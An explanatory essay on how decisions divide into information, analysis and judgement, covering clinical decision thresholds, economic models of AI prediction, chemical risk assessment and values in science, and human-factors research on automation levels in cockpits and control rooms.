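# Information, analysis and judgement in AI-assisted decisions, and where machine assistance becomes riskier

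## What information, analysis and judgement each contribute to a decision

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, distinguishes between information, analysis and judgement, which people tend to run together when they talk about making a decision. Information consists of facts, observations and records that have been gathered but not yet interpreted, such as a patient's temperature or a borrower's repayment history. Analysis is inference from those facts, such as a diagnosis, the probability that the borrower will default, or a forecast of what each option would lead to. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, choosing a course of action, and answering for the result.

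The distinction between information, analysis and judgement is older than computers, but artificial intelligence (AI) has given it a practical use. Software can now do one part of a decision and leave the rest to people, so a hospital or court that adopts such software needs to know which part it is handing over.

### The expected-payoff rule

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty starts from a list of possible actions and a list of states the world might be in. Each state has a probability. Each combination of an action and a state has a payoff, also called a utility, which is a number for how good or bad the outcome would be for the people the decision serves. For each action, multiply the probability of every state by the payoff the action would bring in that state, and add up the products. Then choose the action with the highest total:

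expected payoff of action a = sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(a, s)

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in that state. Information and analysis supply the probabilities. A new test result changes P but nothing else in the calculation. Judgement supplies the list of actions and the payoffs.

Picking the largest total is arithmetic, and a machine can do it without exercising judgement in this sense. *Making Legal Decisions and Managing Legal Risks in an AI World* (Celona, Heggemann and Seiver, 2025) proposes a division of labour along these lines. People specify the permitted alternatives, the information (including probabilities) and their preferences about risk and time. The AI then processes the data and selects the alternative with the best value, but by that point people have already settled almost everything a critic might dispute. The paper's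 description of decision analysis done by people includes a last step, in which someone asks whether the result makes sense and whether anything is missing. That step is there because first lists of options and payoffs are often incomplete.

### A worked example: whether to treat

Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease. Treating a healthy person causes 1 unit of harm, from side effects and wasted time. Missing the disease causes 9 units. The correct choices, treating a sick patient and leaving a healthy one alone, count as zero. The last row of the table changes only the harm from missing the disease, from 9 to 3.

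| Action | Cost if diseased (20%) | Cost if healthy (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Do not treat, a miss costs 9 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Do not treat, a miss costs 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |

If the doctor rates the harm of a missed case at 9, she treats, because the expected harm of treating (0.8) is less than that of not treating (1.8). If she rates it at 3, she does not treat. The facts about the patient and the analysis of them are the same in both cases.

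The decision threshold is the probability at which treating and not treating have the same expected harm. At probability p, the expected harm is (1 − p) × 1 from treating and p × 9 from not treating. These are equal when p = 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a miss is given a weight of 3 instead of 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The patient's probability is 20%, so a doctor who uses the weight of 9 would treat her and a doctor who uses 3 would not. More tests will end their disagreement only if they move the probability below 10% or above 25%.

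*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula for the threshold and credits it to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. The threshold is 1/(1 + B/H). Because only the ratio of B to H matters, the doctor has to judge how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but doesn't have to define a unit of benefit or harm.

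Payoffs also affect how much information is worth collecting. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can order a further test that carries its own risks. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between the two. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and on the treatment's benefits and risks, so the doctor has to judge how much those benefits and risks matter before deciding whether to collect more information.

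Payoffs combine analysis and judgement. Djulbegovic and colleagues also write the threshold as (V × H)/(R × M), which makes the patient's preferences explicit. M is the risk of a bad outcome from the untreated disease, R is the fraction of that risk the treatment removes, and H is now the risk of harm from the treatment itself. Clinical trials can estimate all three, so most of what goes into the payoff here is analysis. V is the only term a trial cannot supply, because it is how bad the patient considers the treatment's harm relative to the harm of the disease. In an invented example, M is 40%, R is one half and H is 2%. A patient who minds both harms equally (V = 1) has a threshold of 10%, and one who minds the treatment's harm two and a half times as much has a threshold of 25%.

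Sinclair, Cook and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a measure doctors use more often, the number of patients they must treat to prevent one bad event. Someone first decides the largest number at which treatment is still worthwhile. If that is 50, and the drug prevents a quarter of events, treatment is justified for patients whose untreated risk exceeds 1/(50 × 0.25), or 8%. For someone who would accept no more than 20, the risk must exceed 20%.

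All of this requires the probabilities and the payoffs to be independent of each other. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that a large class of medical decisions violates this condition. For example, people who have had a blood clot in a vein may take anticoagulants to prevent another. Doctors diagnose a recurrent clot by finding one, so the event that defines the disease is also the event the drug should prevent, and a carelessly built model counts it twice, once in the probabilities and once in the payoffs. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead treat the underlying condition as certain and ask how high the risk of another clot must be before the drug is worth taking. That threshold is (V × H)/R, which is 4% on the invented figures with V = 1. It applies to the risk of another clot, whereas the earlier 10% threshold applied to the probability of disease. They add that many guidelines call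 a five-year recurrence risk above 30% high and one of 3% or less low, but that it is unclear how those cut-offs were calculated.

### Where the options and payoffs come from

The expected-payoff rule starts from a given set of options. Herbert Simon, the American political scientist and economist, described more of the process in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), dividing it into three phases. Intelligence, a term he borrowed from the military, is searching the environment for conditions that call for a decision. Design is inventing and developing possible courses of action and working out their consequences. Choice is selecting one of them.

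Simon's phases only partly match information, analysis and judgement. Noticing that a decision is needed takes more than collecting facts, and design includes both inventing options, which is judgement, and tracing their consequences, which is analysis. Researchers on automation later used four stages, with carrying out the action as a separate stage. Philosophers of science also dispute whether analysis can be free of values. The three-part division is best read as a list of the contributions a decision needs. These may come in any order, and sometimes one person makes several of them at almost the same time.

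Textbook decision theory takes the payoffs as given too. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) ask how a decision-maker learns them. The three economists argue that recent AI is essentially cheap prediction, meaning the use of information one has to generate information one lacks. They define judgement narrowly as working out the payoff of each action in each state, which takes time and effort. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card transaction. If the bank knew for certain whether the transaction was fraudulent, it would need to know only that approving is better than refusing for an honest payment and worse for a fraudulent one. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

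### When better prediction makes judgement more valuable

In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that might yield more or less. The world can be in one of two states. A prediction reveals which one, and judgement reveals what the risky action would yield in a given state. An example that satisfies the model's assumptions shows how prediction and judgement interact. Suppose the two states are equally likely, the safe action yields 6, and the risky action is equally likely to yield 10 or 0 in each state.

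- With neither prediction nor judgement, the risky action is worth 5 on average, so she plays safe and gets 6.
- With a perfect prediction and no judgement she still gets 6, since she knows the state but has no idea what the risky action pays in it.
- With effortless judgement and no prediction, she takes the risk only if it pays 10 in both states, which happens a quarter of the time. Her average is 7.
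- With both, she learns the state and then the payoff in that state. Half the time she takes 10 and half the time 6, for an average of 8.

So a perfect forecast is worth nothing to someone who cannot judge and 1 unit to someone who judges effortlessly. Real judgement takes time, and in the model this delay reduces the decision's value. Let q be the share of that value left after judging one state. With the numbers above, judgement is not worth exercising when q is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and about 0.89, it is worth exercising only if a forecast has narrowed the possible states to one. The forecast's value rises from 0.4 at q = 0.8 to a peak of roughly 1.17 at q = 0.94, then falls to 1 at q = 1.

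At the peak, prediction and judgement switch from being complements to being substitutes, a pattern that Agrawal and colleagues prove more generally. Before the peak, improving one raises the value of the other, because a forecast saves the decision-maker from thinking hard about a situation that will never arise. After it, she can judge quickly enough to work through both possibilities without a forecast, so improving her judgement further helps most when none is available.

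The effect of better prediction also depends on the kind of judgement. In a related model, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, suppose that the risky action may carry a hidden opportunity or a hidden cost which only judgement can detect. Without a forecast, the decision-maker chooses the safe action, so discovering a hidden cost changes nothing, while discovering an opportunity might persuade her to take the risk. When the forecast is good, she takes the risk unless she discovers a hidden cost. Better prediction therefore raises the value of spotting reasons to hold back and lowers the value of spotting reasons to go ahead. For example, a doctor whose software reliably finds the disease will treat by default, and her most useful contribution may be to notice that a patient is allergic to the drug.

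These results are stylised. The 2018 paper acknowledges that its model treats judgement as always accurate, whereas psychologists have documented plenty of bias in human judgement. The 2019 chapter also assumes that only people can judge, which is now dated. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do in a given state, from opportunity judgement, which is recognising an opening to start or improve something. They write that generative AI, which produces text or images on request, now provides aspects of both. In the newer model, better tools always raise the value of opportunity judgement, but they raise the value of payoff judgement only if people do not cut their own effort in response so much that the work succeeds less often.

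### Experience, context, values and accountability

Judgement covers at least four things, and it helps to separate them when asking which parts a machine could supply. Experience is what a doctor has learned from earlier patients about how treatments turn out. Context is what she knows about this patient that isn't in his record, such as that he lives alone and forgets his pills. Values determine how much a year of life counts against a year of side effects. Accountability means that a particular person or body must justify the decision afterwards and bear the consequences if it was wrong.

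Experience and context are kinds of knowledge that a machine might acquire. In the 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues explain that each time a person steps in because of a hidden cost, the intervention becomes data, and with enough interventions the machine can infer when such costs arise. They also list obstacles: rare events leave too few examples to learn from, people may keep information private, and workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. The objection that a program lacks experience is thus a claim about performance. A fair comparison of results can refute it, and may well show that people perform worse. An objection about context is usually about access, and it weakens once someone writes down the missing fact and so turns it into information.

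Values are harder to delegate to a machine. A program might predict what a patient wants, perhaps better than her doctor does, but that prediction is still analysis because it is a claim about her preferences. If she sincerely says otherwise, the program is wrong. More data can improve the estimate of V in the threshold formula, but her own values determine what V should be. When a patient is unconscious and cannot correct the prediction, it may be the best evidence available, though someone still has to decide whether to rely on it.

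The expected-payoff rule does not include accountability. Adding a doctor's fear of a lawsuit to her payoffs will change what she does, but it will not establish who owes the family an explanation. A law or contract can assign that responsibility to the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer, but a program does not acquire it by becoming more accurate. An objection about accountability can therefore still hold when the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaced, and the remedy is to change the institution around the machine.

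### Support, approval and inattention

A decision support system supplies information, analysis or a recommendation, while a person formally makes the decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the machine's output before it takes effect. Automation bias is following a machine's output, or missing what it failed to flag, without checking adequately. An override is a person's departure from the machine's recommendation.

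A person with the formal power to override a machine may seldom use it, and bias is only one possible reason. Agrawal and colleagues (2018) model a person in charge of many kinds of decision, whose judgement gets worse as she monitors more of them. Her best policy is to monitor the kinds with the largest hidden costs and opportunities and let the machine's prediction settle the rest, including some she would have decided better herself. In their terms, she keeps formal authority over the decisions she doesn't monitor, but the machine has real authority. If cases with large hidden costs or opportunities become more common, she concentrates on them and monitors fewer kinds of decision.

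## Chemical regulation: whether analysis can be kept free of values

In 1981 new staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) re-examined the evidence on whether formaldehyde causes cancer. The philosopher Mayo (1988) describes how they erased the highest risk estimates in the agency's earlier assessment. They also gave less weight to studies that had found cancer in rats, and more to studies of people that had found no effect. The resulting Todhunter memorandum, named after a new assistant administrator, concluded that the risk to humans was arguably low and became the basis for a changed evaluation of the hazard.

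Erasing an estimate suppresses information. Changing the relative weight given to rat studies and human studies is harder to condemn, because every assessor has to choose some weighting and the data do not determine which. If analysis always involves such choices, then delegating it to scientists or software also delegates part of the judgement.

### Risk assessment and risk management

The best-known attempt to keep policy wishes out of scientific findings is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators commonly call the Red Book. Congress ordered the study amid disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. The Red Book distinguished risk assessment, which is roughly analysis, from risk management, which is roughly judgement. Risk assessment uses the available facts to define the health effects of exposure to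 a hazard. In risk management, regulators weigh the possible regulations and choose one, taking account of engineering, costs and politics.

An assessment has up to four steps:

1. Hazard identification: determining whether a chemical causes a particular health effect.
2. Dose-response assessment: determining how the probability of that effect changes with the amount of exposure.
3. Exposure assessment: determining how much of the chemical reaches people, before or after regulation.
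4. Risk characterisation: describing the resulting risk to people and how uncertain it is.

The worry was that officials who already wanted to regulate a chemical, or to leave it alone, would steer these steps towards the answer they wanted. The committee accepted that risk managers could properly consider a chemical's economic importance. But it thought that considering this in an assessment would do serious damage, and that even the suspicion of it would deprive the eventual regulation of credibility.

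Some reformers wanted to move the assessors into a separate organisation. The committee advised against this because the main weakness was thin evidence, which a move would not improve, and because assessors in a separate body would respond less well to what regulators needed to know. It asked for independent scientific review and for written assessments that explain each choice the data did not settle. In its history of the subject, EPA credits the Red Book with principles that the agency has since built into its practice.

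### Extrapolating from high doses to low ones

A laboratory would need millions of rats to observe a cancer risk of one in a million directly. Experimenters therefore give large doses to far fewer animals, and assessors use a mathematical curve to estimate the risk at the small doses people encounter. Several curves can fit the same high-dose results but predict different risks at low doses. In the one-hit model, a single biological event can start a cancer, so halving a small dose halves the risk. If a cancer needs two such events, halving the dose cuts the risk to about a quarter.

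The National Research Council committee used dimethylnitrosamine, which causes cancer in rats, to illustrate the problem. Three models of the same experiment gave different estimates of the dose that would cause cancer in one rat in a million: 0.03 parts per billion (one-hit), 0.04 (multistage) and 2.7 (multihit). The largest is 90 times the smallest. (The Red Book's commentary ranks the models in the wrong order, since a smaller dose for the same risk means a more dangerous chemical.) A regulator who set the legal limit at the estimated dose would reject a food containing 1 part per billion under the one-hit model and allow it under the multihit model.

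When the evidence does not settle which curve is right, an assessor might choose a model simply because it is conservative, meaning it errs towards finding a hazard. The committee used the term "risk assessment policy" for choices within an assessment that mix science and policy. It listed 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where an assessor may have to make such a choice. The choice of method for converting animal doses to human doses can by itself change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35.

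The committee proposed inference guidelines, which are rules that fix one option in advance, such as which curve to use, for a whole series of chemicals. Choosing the rule still involves policy, but the guideline makes it harder for an assessor to use a cautious model for a chemical the agency wants to restrict and a lenient one for a chemical it wants to spare.

### What *Understanding Risk* changed

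The Red Book left most public argument about values to risk management, after the assessors had finished. The National Research Council's later report, *Understanding Risk* (1996), argued that this was too late. It argued that risk characterisations had fallen short in several controversial decisions, partly because every assessment starts from somebody's formulation of the problem. If that formulation reflects only one perspective, the assessment is inadequate for people who hold a different one.

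Suppose a city plans a waste incinerator and the assessors calculate how many extra cancers it would cause among all residents. Parents who live next to the site may want to know about asthma, or about the risk to the most exposed child. They would not learn either from a more precise estimate of cancers across the city.

The 1996 committee therefore proposed alternating between analysis and deliberation so that each informs the other. It wrote that affected citizens may have essential information even if they lack technical training. The National Research Council had already reached a similar view in a review of nuclear weapons sites, where it called for public involvement even in planning an assessment and defining its scope.

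Wider participation in the deliberation can bring back the pressure that the Red Book tried to keep out of the assessment, because the interested parties include the company that makes the chemical. The two reports are compatible if deliberation settles which harms to study and how cautious to be, but does not change the tumour counts. That assumes the counts do not depend on values, which a philosophical argument that began thirty years before the Red Book makes doubtful.

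### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting its probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of scientific method and requires value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The usual 5% significance level in statistics is a similar choice, because it sets how often a researcher is willing to make one type of error. Rudner did not rely on the familiar points that scientists choose their topics and have personal biases, since a critic can reply that neither is part of scientific method.

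Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires values, but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should instead report probabilities and let other people act on them. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might be given to children or to pet monkeys.

Suppose tests show a 99% probability that the vaccine batch contains no active virus. A doctor thinks a bad batch would do far more harm in children than a vet thinks it would in monkeys, so she might require a probability of 99.99% before using it, and he might require only 95%. The vet should therefore use the batch, but the doctor should not. If the laboratory only declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, it will mislead one of them, and if it always applies the strictest standard, the vet will throw away vaccine he should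 use. If it reports the 99% probability, both can decide correctly.

The same reasoning counts against building caution into a risk estimate. The Red Book committee noted that worst-case assumptions may be appropriate for deciding which chemicals to test first but inappropriate for deciding how strictly to control a chemical. An official who receives only the cautious figure cannot tell how much caution it already contains.

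Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He wrote that to report that a hypothesis has probability p is to accept another hypothesis about its probability. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis either. Jeffrey seems to be right about the logic, since a person can be 80% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. But a published cancer risk is calculated, and whoever publishes it has relied on a particular curve, set of animals and way of converting doses. Jeffrey admitted that his view faced difficulties that might be fatal to it, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of probability.

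An assessor could publish the results of all three dose-response models and leave the choice to the official. That works for one choice, but ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 different assessments, and someone has to select few enough for a person to read. The assessor could average them instead, but then she has to choose the weights.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She completes his reply by distinguishing private from public decisions. A scientist's private confidence may be vague, but a report to a minister has to contain some definite statement, and its wording and precision will affect what the minister does.

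### Borderline tissue slides

Jeffrey's proposal concerns the end of an investigation, when a scientist would otherwise accept or reject a claim. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists face inductive risk earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

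One of Douglas's cases concerns rats that researchers dosed for two years with dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. According to online reading notes, *Douglas on choices and values in science*, three groups examined the liver slides at different times and got different results because they applied different standards for what counts as a cancerous lesion. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cancers, so dioxin looks less potent, while a lenient standard does the reverse.

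If 10 of 50 slides show clear cancers and 8 are borderline, the strict reader reports cancer in 20% of the rats and the lenient reader in 36%. Every later step starts from one of these figures, and so does any probability that a scientist following Jeffrey's advice would give the regulator.

The pathologist could report the borderline slides separately, but whoever fits the dose-response curve must then decide how to count them. Research on what happens to such lesions would give a better answer. If 60% of them become malignant, the 8 borderline slides count as 4.8 cancers and the total is 14.8 out of 50, or about 30%. Calculating that figure doesn't require anyone to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. Douglas's argument is therefore strongest where such research is missing, and better evidence reduces the need for value judgements. Without that evidence, a pathologist who counts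 only the cancers she is sure of has chosen to miss cancers rather than raise false alarms, even if she thinks of this as ordinary scientific caution.

Douglas asks scientists to think about consequences because they have the same responsibilities as everyone else, including for their mistakes. The consequences of a mistake bear only on how much evidence to demand. They are not evidence that a chemical is safe or a reason to erase an estimate, so concern about the consequences for industry would not excuse the EPA staff who rewrote the formaldehyde assessment.

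### The same choices in a machine-learning model

A machine-learning model is a program that fits a rule to past examples and applies it to new cases. Suppose an agency builds one to predict from a chemical's structure whether the chemical causes cancer, so that laboratories know which untested chemicals to examine first.

The developers first choose the target variable, the outcome the model predicts, which could be any tumour in rats, malignant tumours only, or cancer in people. Rat studies are likely to be the most plentiful, so developers may choose a rat outcome for convenience and thereby settle the old question of how far to trust animal evidence. Harms outside the target, such as birth defects, do not affect the score, much as a bail algorithm's score omits the harm detention does to the defendant.

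The model learns from labels, which here are pathologists' recorded readings of slides. If those pathologists used a strict standard for calling a lesion cancer, the model will reproduce it for every new chemical. Testing the model on more slides read by the same pathologists will not reveal this, because the test labels have the same slant. The model could score 99% accuracy and still miss most of the lesions that a more lenient pathologist would call cancer.

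During training, developers can also make one kind of error count for more than another. Suppose they count each missed carcinogen nine times as heavily as each false alarm. For a chemical whose true probability of causing cancer is p, a standard training method (with enough data and a flexible enough model) will then produce the score

score = 9p / (9p + 1 − p)

A chemical with a 10% probability gets a score of 50%, so anyone who reads the score as a probability will be badly misled. If an official misreads it this way and sets her threshold at 10% because she thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she will flag every chemical that scores above 10%, which means every chemical with a true probability above about 1.2%. The developers have already applied the factor of nine, and she unknowingly applies it again.

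The last choice is the cut-off above which the software raises an alert. In practice, the budget may determine it. If there is only enough money for laboratories to test 50 chemicals a year, the agency will probably set the cut-off so that about 50 are flagged, and accept however many carcinogens are missed as a result.

Jeffrey's division of labour works for the error costs and the cut-off. Developers can train the model with equal weights, check that its scores match observed frequencies, and let each user set the cut-off. It does not work for the target and the labels, because a model cannot produce a probability until someone has decided what it is the probability of and which past cases count as instances.

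### What a separation of roles can still do

The Red Book committee concluded that the mixing of science and policy "cannot be eliminated", and it did not claim that its distinction would make assessments free of values. But it also concluded that assessors can identify most of the places where policy enters and state their reasons. Rudner had earlier reached a similar conclusion, arguing that objectivity lies at least in being precise about the value judgements an inquiry contains.

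If a binding guideline had fixed in advance how to weigh rat studies against human ones, the formaldehyde memorandum would have had to follow it or openly justify a departure. A guideline also answers a democratic objection to Douglas, that a pathologist's values have no special claim to decide what risks the public should run. Officials who answer to the public can set the standard, and the pathologist can apply it. An agency could still adopt lenient rules for every chemical, but critics would be able to see them. The committee also wanted guidelines flexible enough to admit unusual evidence, and each exception gives an official who prefers a particular answer some room to pursue it.

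The equivalent for the screening model is a published statement of the target, the labelling standard, the error weights and the cut-off, with the results under the main alternatives and the name of the official who approved each choice. It can include only choices that somebody noticed. The Red Book committee observed that scientists weighing evidence mix fact, experience and personal values in ways that even they may be unable to separate. An independent second reading can expose some of what the first reader missed, as it did when different groups examined the same rat livers.

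## Cockpits and control rooms: the step from analysis to recommended action

A pilot who hears a collision alarm has seconds to respond, so she has little chance to question it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have therefore tested whether it is safer for a machine to describe a situation or to recommend a response.

The best-known review of these experiments concluded that people cope much worse with a failure if the machine was choosing actions for them than if it was only analysing the situation. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than the headline figures suggest, and an experiment with professional nuclear operators did not find the expected pattern.

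### Four stages, each with its own level

A machine may take over several steps between a radar signal and a change of course. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, grouped such steps into four stages. In a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, the stages would look like this:

1. Information acquisition: the system detects nearby aircraft and shows the pilot where they are.
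2. Information analysis: it works out which of them will come dangerously close.
3. Decision and action selection: it recommends a response, such as climbing.
4. Action implementation: it flies the climb through the autopilot.

The first two stages correspond to information and analysis. The third takes over part of judgement, because advice to climb already reflects a trade-off between the danger of a collision and the disruption of an unnecessary manoeuvre. A pilot who hears only "climb" doesn't learn how likely a collision is or how the two were weighed. The fourth stage falls outside the division between information, analysis and judgement.

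Designers can also choose how much of each stage to automate. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives examples for collision avoidance. When little of the analysis is automated, the display shows all the nearby traffic, and when most of it is, the display shows only the aircraft likely to be the greatest threat. When little of the decision-making is automated, the system offers options, such as climbing or turning left. A highly automated system picks one and may carry it out. In between, it might wait for the pilot's approval, or act unless she vetoes it. Different stages can be automated to different degrees. A hospital could let software make the whole diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor, or let the doctor's own diagnosis trigger an automatic prescription.

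Parasuraman and colleagues judge automation designs first by their effects on the people using them. Automation can change people's workload, make them complacent or let their skills fade. It can also reduce their situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The effects on people come first because automation changes what they do as well as replacing some of it. A collision alarm that is almost always right could still be a poor design if pilots stop watching the traffic.

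### What 18 experiments found

The more a machine does, the more it is expected to help when it works, and the worse people are expected to perform when it fails. Wickens calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch, with Wickens and two others, tested it in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, each experiment had to vary the degree of automation (DOA) and measure performance on the automated task, along with either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before it. Eighteen experiments met these criteria.

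One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it automates a later stage, or automates the same stage at a higher level, or both. This definition ranks systems but does not measure how much they differ. It also cannot rank a system that automates an early stage heavily against one that automates a late stage lightly, though none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

The team summarised each experiment with Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Each pair of systems in an experiment counts as agreeing if the more automated system also gave better performance, and as disagreeing if it gave worse. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. It runs from −1 to +1.

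Suppose an experiment compares manual work, an aid that shows a diagnosis and an aid that recommends an action. If performance improves at each step, all three pairs agree and tau is +1. If the diagnosis doesn't help but the recommendation beats both alternatives, two pairs agree and one is tied, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about +0.82. The team treated statistically insignificant differences as ties, then averaged tau across experiments.

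| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Main task, after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The evidence that automation helps when it works is much stronger than the evidence that it does harm when it fails. The p-values are one-sided, meaning they come from tests for effects in the predicted direction only. This is defensible when there is a clear theoretical reason to expect that direction, but two-sided tests would double the p-values to about 0.06 for performance after a failure and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the usual 5% threshold.

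Some experiments measured situation awareness by asking participants what was going on, but the team also counted mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. That makes it harder to explain the mistakes by lost awareness. Wickens calls the effect on awareness weak, though significant, and warns that its correlation with performance does not necessarily imply a cause.

Tau also doesn't measure how much performance changed. An experiment that compares only two systems scores −1 whenever the more automated one gives significantly worse results after a failure, whether the operators reacted a second late or lost control of the plant. The averages therefore indicate how consistently automation helped or hurt, but a designer can't use them to calculate whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

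### The figure of −0.90

Onnasch's team next looked for what might explain why some experiments showed a stronger trade-off than others. Six had compared systems on either side of the boundary between information analysis and action selection. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The team concluded that people become much more vulnerable when a machine chooses for them what to do. Where it matters that people can take over, the team recommended keeping them at least partly involved in both choosing and carrying out actions.

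The individual results show that the −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four had no result for performance after a breakdown. The two scored −0.82 and −1, which average about −0.91. Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, who both co-wrote the meta-analysis, also worked on both of these experiments. This doesn't make the results wrong, but two experiments from one research group are weak evidence for a general rule about automation.

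The boundary analysis was also post hoc, meaning the team did it after looking at the main results. The team tested several other possible explanations, including participants' experience, the number of tasks they had to handle at once and the design of the displays, and found no clear effect of any of these. Testing several explanations makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance. In the team's favour, the distinction between assessing a situation and acting on it was already well established in psychology.

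Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. The expert studies did not show a noticeably different trade-off, but three studies are hardly enough to rule one out. Results from novices can still be informative. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control-room tasks. It then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator and reported that the simulator results further validated the earlier findings.

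### Status displays and commands

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two cockpit aids for handling aircraft icing. A status display shows the condition of the aircraft, while a command display shows the pilot what to do about it. The researchers divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, giving one group no aid, one the status display and one the command display. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches involving icing, during which the researchers varied the accuracy of the aid, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

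When the information was accurate, both displays helped pilots handle the ice. When it was inaccurate, pilots using the displays did worse than those with no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

This is probably because a status display gives the pilot a chance to catch the error before acting on it. A pilot may need to lower the nose if ice on the wings causes a stall, but raise it if the ice is on the tail. If the display shows that the ice is on the tail, she can check this against how the aircraft is handling before she decides what to do. If it shows only an instruction to raise the nose, she has to infer the diagnosis before she can question it.

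This experiment was one of the six in the boundary analysis, but its results with inaccurate information did not contribute to the −0.90, which covers only complete breakdowns. After a breakdown, the operator knows she has lost the aid and must remember how to do the task herself, whereas when the aid gives bad advice, she first has to notice that something is wrong. The icing experiment is therefore separate evidence that recommendations are riskier than descriptions, though the evidence is modest because each group had nine pilots.

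Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. This is too strict as a general rule, because a command that is very rarely wrong might do enough good to make up for its failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct status display is worth 1 unit compared with having no aid, and a correct command 2 units. A wrong status display costs 5 units and a wrong command 50. If the aid is wrong with probability p, the expected payoffs are:

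status display: 1 × (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p

command display: 2 × (1 − p) − 50p = 2 − 52p

The two displays are equally valuable when the aid is wrong about 2.2% of the time (p = 1/46). If it is wrong 1% of the time, the command display is better (1.48 against 0.94). If it is wrong 5% of the time, the status display is worth 0.70 and the command display is worth −0.60, which is worse than no aid.

The designer therefore needs to know how often the aid will be wrong and how bad its mistakes will be, which are the secondary criteria of Parasuraman and colleagues. An average failure rate may mislead her, because the aid may fail mostly in unfamiliar conditions, where the icing experiment found that bad information does the most damage.

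### Why choosing might help people take over

Onnasch's team explained the boundary by the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given. On this account, operators who choose each action keep an up-to-date picture of the system and can take over quickly, but they gradually lose that picture if they watch a machine choose instead. Wickens adds that people may stop monitoring a machine that has been reliable, and that long use can erode manual skill. The same concern about skill arises with doctors who use AI.

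An experiment with a simulated NASA robotic arm shows how this can happen. Wickens describes three groups who controlled the arm using views from three cameras. The first group steered by hand, and the second did the same with an orange line on the screen showing the correct path. In the third, an autopilot followed the line. After several hours of practice with perfect automation, the participants completed six trials without a fault. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led the arm into a table, and the warning that should have sounded near an obstacle also failed.

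While the automation worked, participants were faster and more accurate with the line than without it, and better still with the autopilot. On the seventh trial, the autopilot group did worst at avoiding the table and the no-go zone around it, while the line group did little worse than the manual-control group. The experiment appears to be one of the 18 in the meta-analysis, so it illustrates the trade-off but does not independently confirm it.

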